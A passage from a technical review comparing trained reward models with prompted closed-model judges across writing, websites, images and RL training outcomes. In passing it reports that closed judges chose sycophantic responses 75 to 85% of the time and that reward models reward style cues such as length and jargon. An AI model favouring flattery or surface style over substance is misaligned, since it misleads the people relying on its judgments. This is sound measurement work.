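| Qwen 7B, verdict only | Trained judge | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed judge | 73.1% |
| Trained judge that reasons first | Trained judge | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight judge | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Closed judge | 70.2% |
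| o4-mini | Closed judge | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Closed judge | 63.0% |

An 8-billion-parameter reward model predicted this forum's votes better than any of the closed models. Its 5-point lead on 2,480 pairs is too large to be chance.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that scalar reward models, which output a single number, did hardly better than guessing on its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. The benchmark has 1,800 pairs of responses, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in eight genres from poetry to promotional writing. Twenty chat models wrote the responses. The researchers screened out those with serious grammatical or factual errors, and trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators agreed on the order, the scores differed by a point or more, and the lengths were not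 too different.

The four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and the 14 prompted judges 53.9%. The averages hide wide differences.

| Ranker | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Trained judge | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Closed judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Trained judge | 62.5% | 62.6% |
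| Claude Opus 4 | Closed judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| o3, high effort | Closed judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Ying and colleagues call both averages statistically indistinguishable from chance, but some individual models did differ from chance. The standard error on the English pairs is about 1.4 points, which puts Gemini 2.5 Pro and RM-Mistral-7B far above 50%. On the Chinese pairs, o3 was significantly below 50%, so it chose the writing the annotators liked less more often than the writing they preferred.

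The paper lists the same English scores for two scalar reward models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Without those two rows, the scalar average would be 54.7%. The abstract also credits generative reward models as a group with 81.8%, which is one model's English score. Two related models that also reason before giving a verdict scored between 50% and 63%. In LitBench, training a judge to reason first lowered its accuracy, so reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the 81.8%.

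The two studies seem to disagree about scalar reward models because they tested models with different training. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of choices from the same forum as the test data. Ying and colleagues used four existing reward models, one of them built for mathematics, and trained none on creative writing. Their test pairs may also be harder, because screening had already removed the obviously flawed responses. A scalar reward model can evidently learn to predict literary preferences, but these four had learned little about them from their general training data.

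*RewardBench* (2024) gives an earlier hint of the same effect. Some reward models that did well on its older human preference datasets had been trained on data from the same sources, although other strong reward models had not.

### Choices between websites

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* makes a more recent comparison, using human choices from July 2026. Users of Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, described a website they wanted, tried two versions built by anonymous models and voted for one. The researchers kept 6,858 choices after removing ties, failed builds and votes by people who had spent less than a minute on the sites.

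The reward model was trained on 20,160 earlier choices from the same source, starting from the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It was compared with two prompted closed models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model was given the code alone, the code with a screenshot, or the code with a recording of an AI agent using the site for up to 30 steps.

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of the votes when it saw only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot and 69.1% with the recording. GPT-5.6 Luna did about equally well in every condition. The reward model reached 70.2% with the recording according to the paper's introduction, or 70.8% according to its results section. It therefore led Gemini by 1.1 or 1.7 points, while each score has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. With code alone, it led by 2.6 points.

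Training on choices from the same source thus gave at most a small advantage over a cheap closed model that had good evidence. The researchers chose both judges for their low cost and did not test a top closed model on these votes. A stronger judge might close the gap.

The reward model may also be close to the highest accuracy possible when people disagree, since each label is one person's vote. In a separate experiment on games, increasing its size from 9 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Accuracy varied more between kinds of website. One version of the reward model predicted 73.2% of choices between games but 64.3% of those between consumer products. Many users will notice when a game doesn't respond to the keyboard, whereas the choice between two working shop pages is closer to pure taste.

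### Images

The results for images favour closed judges much more clearly. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing an image, mixing text and images, and solving visual problems. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% to 80%, depending on the task, compared with 66% to 75% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and over 90% for humans.

The way the researchers selected pairs makes the gap between judges and people look wider, because it removed pairs that judges find easy and pairs that people find hard. For the three image-making tasks, nine chat models first judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. They then dropped pairs on which the human annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. About half the pairs remained, and people agreed with one another on 95.6% of them.

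The first filter can lower a judge's measured accuracy by removing easy pairs. In a hypothetical case where easy pairs were a third of the total, a judge that was right on 95% of them and 70% of the rest would score 78% before filtering and 70% after. The visual problems need separate treatment because their labels depend on whether the answer and reasoning are correct.

Models trained on human preferences did worse than the best closed judges on every task the researchers tested them on. The table's editing column covers only single-image edits, and its last column covers only problems with text answers.

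| Ranker | Type | Text to image | Editing | Visual problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed judge | 70.5% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open-weight judge | 64.1% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| HPSv3 | Trained | 60.2% | – | – |
| UnifiedReward | Trained | 59.8% | – | 55.1% |
| EditReward | Trained | – | 67.2% | – |
| ImageReward | Trained | 54.0% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Open-weight judge | 50.4% | 57.8% | 53.7% |

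HPSv3, UnifiedReward and EditReward all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest judge in the table. Training on preferences made them 9 to 10 points more accurate than that model at judging image generation and editing, but only 1.4 points more accurate on visual problems. EditReward also matched an open judge several times its size. These gains did not make up for a much weaker starting model.

Every judge was less accurate when comparing two images from the same generator than when comparing images from different ones. GPT-5 scored 75.6% on pairs from different generators and 66.8% on pairs from the same generator, which is the more relevant figure for training.

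### Shared taste or one group's habits

Training on human choices from the same domain may teach a reward model tastes that a chat model does not apply when simply asked which response is better. It may also teach the reward model the surface habits of one group of voters, which would help little with other people or newer responses. The first explanation fits the evidence better when the voters stay the same, but the second becomes more plausible when they change.

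Fein and colleagues tried six prompts on each family of judge models and kept the best one for each. Three of the prompts asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and two of these described what Reddit users look for, such as original ideas and satisfying endings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still finished 5 points behind the reward models trained on 43,827 examples of Reddit users' choices.

The researchers then tested their reward model against the preferences of other readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain preferred its top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41%. Some of what the model had learned from Reddit therefore carried over to different readers and to stories by chat models. But 57% is modest, given that the two stories were at opposite ends of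 the model's ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance in this test, although 40 prompts are too few for a precise comparison.

Another LitBench experiment shows how easily a reward model learns a bias from its training data. When Fein and colleagues trained one on pairs without correcting for length, it chose the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy on the length-corrected test stopped rising at 70%. They could remove this pattern because they knew to look for it, but the votes may contain others. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

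The website results suggest that preferences learned from one generation of models can still apply to the next. The reward model was trained only on choices people made before the test period, so it had to rank websites newer and more advanced than any it had seen, and it still did at least as well as Gemini 3 Flash. However, the voters in both periods came from the same platform, so the results cannot show whether other people would agree with the reward model.

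The image results suggest the opposite. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* suggests that several trained models did badly because they had learned from the output of older image generators, whose typical faults differ from those of current ones. This fits the idea that trained models learn surface habits, but they were also probably much smaller than the closed judges. Separating the two causes would require training a model as strong as GPT-5 on recent image preferences, then testing it on the choices of a different group of people.

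## What does training on preference data add to the same model?

A reward model and a prompted judge may score differently on a leaderboard because their underlying language models already differed in how well they could tell good responses from bad ones, as well as because the reward model was then trained on preference data. Skywork-V2's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, combines the difference between Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini with the effect of 26 million training pairs. Separating the two effects requires experiments that start from the same model, which outsiders can run only on open models. Most of the models tested this way have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

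### Llama 3.1 8B before and after training

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, compared prompted and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. As a prompted judge, the model either named the better response straight away or reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained several versions on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs covering general requests:

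- A Bradley-Terry reward model scores each response separately.
- GenRM keeps the chat format and learns to name the better response directly.
- STaR-SFT writes its own reasoning about each pair and learns to imitate the attempts that reached the right verdict.
- STaR-DPO also learns from the failed attempts, using DPO to make successful reasoning more likely than unsuccessful reasoning.

They tested every version on UltraFeedback pairs held back from training and on RewardBench, which was unfamiliar to all of them.

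| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | 52.3% | 60.6% |
| Prompted, reasoning first | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 73–74% | below 78.9% |
| GenRM | 73–74% | 78.9% |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9% | 81.9% |

Without training or reasoning, Llama scored barely above chance on UltraFeedback, and training raised its accuracy by more than 20 points. But reasoning alone raised the untrained model to 68%, so training on preference data added only about 6 points over the best prompting method. A comparison that doesn't let the judge reason, such as Nandakishore's test of Qwen3-32B with 64 tokens per reply, will therefore overstate the value of training. Some of the 6 points may also come from learning the labelling model's rating patterns, since UltraFeedback's labels are a language model's ratings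 and the test pairs came from the same source.

The trained versions were no longer level on RewardBench, where STaR-DPO came first and GenRM beat the Bradley-Terry model. The paper gives two different scores for the prompted model with reasoning, so STaR-DPO's gain over it was between 4 and 7 points and GenRM's was between 1 and 4. STaR-DPO did especially well on safety, scoring 91.0% compared with 81.8% for the best conventional reward model.

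A second experiment used UltraInteract, a set of multi-step problems in maths, coding and logic, and produced a much sharper reversal.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | RewardBench, other sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, reasoning first | 68.8% | 76.6% | 78.0% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | about 94% | below 50% | below 75% |
| GenRM | about 94% | 70.8% | below 75% |
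| STaR-DPO | 90.2% | 87.2% | 75.0% |

The Bradley-Terry model scored 25 points higher than the prompted judge on pairs like its training data, but did worse than random guessing on RewardBench's reasoning problems. It had probably learned some feature that goes with right steps in UltraInteract but often with wrong ones in RewardBench. Of the trained versions in the table, only STaR-DPO beat the untrained model on the RewardBench reasoning problems. It led by about 11 points there, half its lead on UltraInteract, and scored 3 points below the untrained model on everything else.

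Accuracy also fell when Mahan and colleagues trained Llama entirely on explanations written by GPT-4, a stronger model. It scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained model on both. A version trained first on GPT-4's explanations and then on its own reached 71.7% and 78.3%. The researchers suspect that explanations unlike the model's own are easy for it to imitate on familiar pairs but mislead it on new ones.

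### How much depends on the starting model

While building RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues at Ai2 trained about 120 reward models, varying the starting model, the preference data, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The next table shows their best result for each starting model trained on the same mix of Tülu and Skywork data. The first five models descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has been pretrained but not taught to chat.

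| Starting model | Average | Ties | Maths | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Base | 64.9 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 36.2 |
| Tülu 8B, instruction tuning only | 68.2 | 60.6 | 57.9 | 73.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 | 38.8 |
| Tülu 8B, after DPO | 68.7 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 75.2 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 38.8 |
| Tülu 8B, after reinforcement learning | 68.7 | 62.8 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 84.8 | 86.4 | 40.0 |
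| Llama 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 76.4 | 61.7 | 74.3 | 90.7 | 89.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 7B Base | 68.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 69.9 | 80.8 | 83.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 87.6 | 71.6 | 74.7 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 44.4 |

With the same preference data, starting from Llama 8B Instruct instead of Llama 8B Base raised the score by 7.9 points. Pairs of runs with identical settings differed by only about one point, so chance does not explain the gain. But almost half of it comes from the Ties domain, which has just 102 items. Without Ties, the gain shrinks to 5.1 points. Maths accuracy hardly changed.

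Some strengths and weaknesses of the chat models carried over to the reward models built on them. The Qwen models are strong at maths, and the reward models built on them were the best at judging maths. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model did at least as well on maths as one built on Llama 70B Instruct. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the average by 3.3 points for Llama Instruct and 4.0 for the instruction-tuned Tülu model, which was less than the gain from Meta's chat training.

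The Tülu preference data helped most with factuality and the Skywork data with focus and safety. A reward model trained on both sets kept most of each advantage. Llama 8B Instruct trained on the combined data scored 74.3 on factuality, compared with 75.4 with Tülu alone and 62.5 with Skywork alone. On focus it scored 90.7, compared with 76.2 with Tülu alone and 92.3 with Skywork alone.

| Starting model | Tülu data | Skywork data | Both |
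|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Tülu 8B, instruction tuning only | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tülu 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |

As a control, Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on Tülu data with reversed labels. Three of these models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, while choosing at random would score about 25. Training on preference data can evidently override the starting model's existing ability to recognize good responses, so starting with a strong model doesn't protect against bad labels.

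Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested a wider range of starting models. They trained 40 chat models of up to 10 billion parameters on the same small NVIDIA dataset and scored them on the first RewardBench. The best models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, scored 3% to 14% higher than a Llama 3 model of similar size. Still, half of the leaderboard's top 30 reward models at the time used Llama 3.

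Their results agree with Ai2's that chat training helps. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Base scored 72.9, one built on Llama 8B Instruct 83.2, and one built on the instruction-tuned Tülu model 84.2. Reward models built on later stages of Tülu scored lower, at 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Ai2, which used far more preference data, found no such decline. The additional data may have offset the decline, but the two studies also used different benchmarks.

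The starting model can affect the values a reward model's scores favour, as well as its accuracy. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had ten leading public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". When the same developer trained a reward model from each on the same preferences, the Llama-based one ranked "Freedom" highest and the Gemma-based one ranked "Love" highest.

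The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models on identical data. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of it, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after that much data. One-word answers are very different from ordinary chatbot responses, so the effect on everyday rankings could be small.

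### A reward model that outscored its labeller

Like ArmoRM, a reward model trained from Llama 8B Instruct outscored the model that labelled its training data. It scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2 after training only on the Tülu data, which GPT-4o had labelled, while GPT-4o scored 64.9 as a prompted judge. The table compares GPT-4o with all six models that Malik and colleagues trained only on the Tülu data.

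| Ranker | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 64.9 | 56.8 | 33.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 75.4 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.1 |
| Tülu 70B, instruction tuning only | 66.2 | 79.6 | 32.5 | 65.6 | 83.1 | 63.2 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 69.1 | 31.9 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 62.4 |
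| Tülu 8B, instruction tuning only | 63.5 | 74.3 | 35.6 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 56.1 |
| Tülu 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 72.4 | 35.0 | 61.7 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 51.2 |
| Tülu 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 72.6 | 33.1 | 63.4 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 49.1 |

Only two of the six beat GPT-4o overall, but all six beat it on factuality, by 12 to 23 points, and did worse than it on Ties. Averaged over the other four domains, Llama 8B Instruct scored 68.0, GPT-4o scored 63.6, and the remaining five scored between 61 and 63. The results to explain are therefore the lead that all six have on factuality and Llama's lead in almost every domain.

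**Averaging out noise.** Training can remove a labeller's random mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o picks the better response 70% of the time on some recognisable kind of pair. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

σ(r_better − r_worse) = 0.7

which means a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Any positive difference puts the better response on top, so the reward model would rank all such pairs correctly after learning from labels that were wrong 30% of the time. Consistent mistakes get worse in the same way. If GPT-4o were right only 40% of the time, the best-fitting difference would be −0.41 and the reward model would always be wrong.

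This fits the factuality results, because GPT-4o also helped decide which responses in that domain were correct. A reward model that reproduces GPT-4o's usual judgment would do well there even where that judgment is wrong. Lail and Markham's gains from averaging eight ratings also suggest that single verdicts are quite noisy. But averaging should help in every domain, whereas five of the six reward models had no overall advantage outside factuality. GPT-4o may also have labelled the Tülu pairs under a prompt that emphasized accuracy more than the general one it received as a judge.

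Tied ratings are a weak explanation for any points GPT-4o lost to models trained on preference data, which give finer scores. GPT-4o's published score is the better of its results from rating responses and from picking the best one, and picking produces no ties. Coarse scores are even an advantage in the Ties domain, where Ai2's code always uses ratings, because the scoring there favors a small spread among right answers, and a judge that gives every right answer a 9 has no spread.

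The lead over GPT-4o depended on the starting model. When trained on the same labels, Llama 8B Instruct scored 5.9 points higher than the instruction-tuned Tülu 8B. Llama led GPT-4o by only 4.5 points, so the lead would have disappeared if training had started from Tülu. Llama 8B Instruct is a weaker chat model than GPT-4o, but Meta had already trained it with its own reward models and preference data, so some of its judgment did not come from GPT-4o.

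Each reward model's score is its best across several settings and random seeds, while GPT-4o had two attempts. Identical runs differed by about a point, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. Taking the best of nine equally good runs would then overstate a model's score by about one point on average, too little to explain a 4.5-point lead.

Llama's overall lead thus comes mostly from its starting point, while less noisy labels or a better labelling prompt probably explain the factuality scores. A provider could get a better ranker in the same way by training on labels from its own chat model, though four of the six reward models here were worse than the judge whose labels they were trained on.

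### Length and formatting

Training turns a tendency in the labels into a rule, so a reward model can also learn to reward features that accompany good responses without making them good. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured this for response style. They took 1,327 prompts in chat, coding, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response, and wrote every response in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine pairs per prompt.

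In easy pairs, the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted. In normal pairs, the two responses have the same style, and in hard pairs, the incorrect response is longer or more heavily formatted. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a way of removing such biases, points out that a reward model relying on content should do well on all three. One relying only on style would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones.

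| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 84.6% | 72.2% | 50.2% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron-4 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested, but it did worse than chance on hard pairs and got only 28.4% of the hard maths pairs right. In one example, a different reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

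Not every model has this bias. SOLAR, a chat model trained with DPO and scored through its implicit reward, did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it slightly favoured the plainer style. The Nemotron model was less affected than most, possibly because NVIDIA's annotators rated verbosity separately from correctness.

The benchmark's main results include no closed judges, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on the same kinds of pairs. For each of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), GPT-4o rewrote a response to each of 100 questions to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people then judged each pair. The researchers compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three closed judges: GPT-4o, Gemini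 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The reward models and the closed judges both often disagreed with people, and neither group was clearly better. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they contradicted the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The closed judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people and the reward models chose it about half the time. Closed chat models have also gone through preference training, so their faults may have a similar origin.

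Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the Skywork data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the two responses, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn to add ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the score of any response with a list. People in the test also preferred lists, so this bias did little harm. The training labels favoured jargon only slightly, at 54.4%, but the reward models chose it much more often than people did.

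Because the problem comes from the data, developers can partly correct it there. The researchers trained the reward models further on added pairs in which the rejected response had an exaggerated feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over lists and sycophancy rose by about 4 to 5 points because the training overcorrected for them.

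### Rewording and familiar outputs

Reward models can also change their ranking when the wording changes but the meaning does not. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edits to RewardBench items, from paraphrases and typing errors to extra quotation marks. In RewardBench's maths section, every correct solution gave its answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong one gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping these formats lowered one leading reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so the model had relied partly on the format.

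Accuracy fell for all ten models tested, sometimes below chance. The three language models that name the better response were about as fragile as the seven models that output scores. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeated the test on reward models built from Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and likewise attributes the problem to formatting cues and harmless quirks in the training data.

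Wu and colleagues found a partial remedy. They trained a reward model on human ratings and added a penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ:

loss = (r(x,y) − s)² + α(r(x,y) − r(x,ỹ))²

Here x is the prompt, s is the human rating and α sets the strength of the penalty. On chat items, the average loss of accuracy after editing fell from 15.3 to 7.9 points. The model also became more resistant to kinds of edits that were not in its training data, such as a stray answer placed before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it. But its accuracy on the original chat items dropped from 93.6% to 90.5%.

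This test included no closed chat models. Prompted judges change their verdicts when the order of two responses is swapped, so rewording probably affects them too. They can also favor a response for its length. In an example from Mahan and colleagues, a user asks for two ocean species, and one response names two while the other names three. Prompted Llama preferred the longer answer for its detail, whereas STaR-DPO took into account that the user had asked for two.

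Reward models tend to favour text from their own model family. Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight chat models to 977 prompts and had reward models rank them. Reward models built on Llama, Tülu and Qwen each ranked their own family's responses higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data. Reward models trained on Tülu preferences also ranked Tülu's responses higher, whatever their starting model, so preference data can add a second bias of this kind. Other researchers have found that prompted judges favour their own outputs too, but nobody has measured the judges' bias and the reward models' bias on a common scale.

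### What this suggests about in-house reward models

A company such as OpenAI can start its reward models from much stronger language models than Llama 8B. The experiments on open models suggest this helps, since larger models and models with good chat training made better reward models from the same data. Ahrabian and colleagues found that chat models' scores on several standard tests correlate at 0.8 or more with the accuracy of the reward models built from those models. But the scores were poor at identifying the few best starting models, so a provider's strongest chat model may not produce its best reward model. Unlike outsiders, the provider can also start from any intermediate version of its model.

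Whether the in-house reward model (C) beats the closed chat model as a prompted judge (A) is a separate question, because a stronger model improves both. On UltraFeedback, prompted Llama with reasoning was wrong on 32% of pairs and the trained versions on about 26%, so training removed roughly a fifth of the errors. If training removed the same share of errors from a closed judge that is right 85% of the time, the resulting reward model would be right 88% of the time. That is a guess based on one small model from 2024. Anthropic's 2022 results suggest that training helps less as models grow.

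The measured gain would also depend heavily on the test. Providers mostly check reward models on comparisons similar to their training data, where the Llama experiments showed gains of 6 to 25 points. On a public benchmark, the gain could be much smaller or negative, as it was for the model trained on UltraInteract. A provider could therefore truthfully report that its reward model is far more accurate than its chat model, while an outsider with access to both found the chat model more accurate on RewardBench 2.

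The benefit of training is even less certain for strong reasoning models, because a Bradley-Terry reward model scores responses without writing out its reasoning first. Written reasoning raised o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeBench by more than 11 points. Training more than made up for the loss of written reasoning in Llama 8B on UltraFeedback, but Llama 8B had much less reasoning ability to lose. A provider could keep the reasoning by training its judge to reason, for example with reinforcement learning, and xAI may have done so for Grok 4.1. No public experiment compares a reasoning model of that strength with a conventional reward model built from the same weights.

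## Does the more accurate ranker give the better training reward?

The more accurate ranker often does not give the better training reward. A reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it picks the best of several responses, but a poor predictor of how good a policy trained with it will be. Studies that use judges as rewards have found similar mismatches, though the judges were open-weight models rather than closed ones.

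### The same reward models in best-of-16 and in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in both uses. Across 113 reward models used for best-of-16 sampling, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of the responses each model picked. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the results best, and scores in the maths domain predicted maths and coding results especially well.

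The correlation could be weaker for a strong policy. The researchers generated the responses with a fairly weak model, Tülu 3 8B after instruction tuning only. They also tried stronger models, but these got so many of the 16 responses right that which response was chosen revealed little about the reward model.

For reinforcement learning, they ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each run from the same Tülu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows ten of the runs. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their figures can be compared only within a column.

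| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu, labels reversed | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu, labels reversed | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tülu 8B | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
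| Llama 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tülu 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 8B | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Twelve of the 17 reward models matched the policy, meaning they came from the Tülu family and had learned from prompts like those used in PPO. Three of these were the controls with reversed labels, and their policies scored at most 56.4. The other nine scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on the benchmark, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so extra accuracy above a fairly low threshold made no visible difference. For comparison, a Tülu model trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data scores 60.3.

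The three reward models built on Llama 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained with them using PPO scored only 54.5 to 56.4. A policy trained with a reward model whose labels were deliberately reversed, and whose benchmark score was 42.0, did at least as well. Among the 14 reward models with normal labels, the benchmark score correlated at 0.66 with the best-of-16 result and at −0.72 with the PPO result. The negative correlation comes from the five mismatched reward models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

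Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of mismatch. Training the reward model only on Skywork prompts hurt somewhat, and building it on a different chat model from the policy hurt more. The larger effect is surprising because Llama 8B Instruct and Tülu 8B both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base. Training the Llama-based reward model only on Tülu data did not solve the problem, and still led to a score of just 56.4. The gap remained when the researchers reran these reward models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

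None of the 17 models was a closed judge. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the policy, which also ruled out other model families. They do not name the 113 models in the best-of-16 test but describe them all as reward models.

If judges also work best with policies from their own model family, a closed judge will always be mismatched with a policy built outside the provider's company. The provider can build its reward model from the same family as its policy, and could then have good reason to train with that reward model even if its chat model scored higher on a public benchmark.

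Best-of-N is easier to predict partly because it uses the scores only to pick the top response, which is also what RewardBench 2 mostly measures. It also can't change the policy's behaviour very far. A response that the policy writes with probability p appears among 16 samples with probability at most 16p, so best-of-16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely. PPO has no such limit, and over many updates it can make a rare kind of response common if the reward model overrates it.

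### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show mathematically that accuracy leaves out something that training needs. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas the speed of training also depends on how far apart they are. For a given prompt x, they define the reward variance as

Var = E[(r(x,y) − r̄)²]

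where y is a response sampled from the policy, r(x,y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable number for each possible response. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, the push on a response's number is

push = π(y) × (r(x,y) − r̄)

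where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes that response. Suppose a policy writes four responses with probability 0.25 each, and two reward models both rank them correctly.

| Response | Reward A | Push from A | Reward B | Push from B | Either reward, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | +0.1125 | 0.52 | +0.00375 | +1.34 |
| Second | 0.60 | +0.0375 | 0.51 | +0.00125 | +0.45 |
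| Third | 0.30 | −0.0375 | 0.50 | −0.00125 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0.00 | −0.1125 | 0.49 | −0.00375 | −1.34 |

A and B both have an accuracy of 100%, but B's push is 30 times weaker and its variance 900 times lower. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. This minimum time is about ten times longer for B than for A. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

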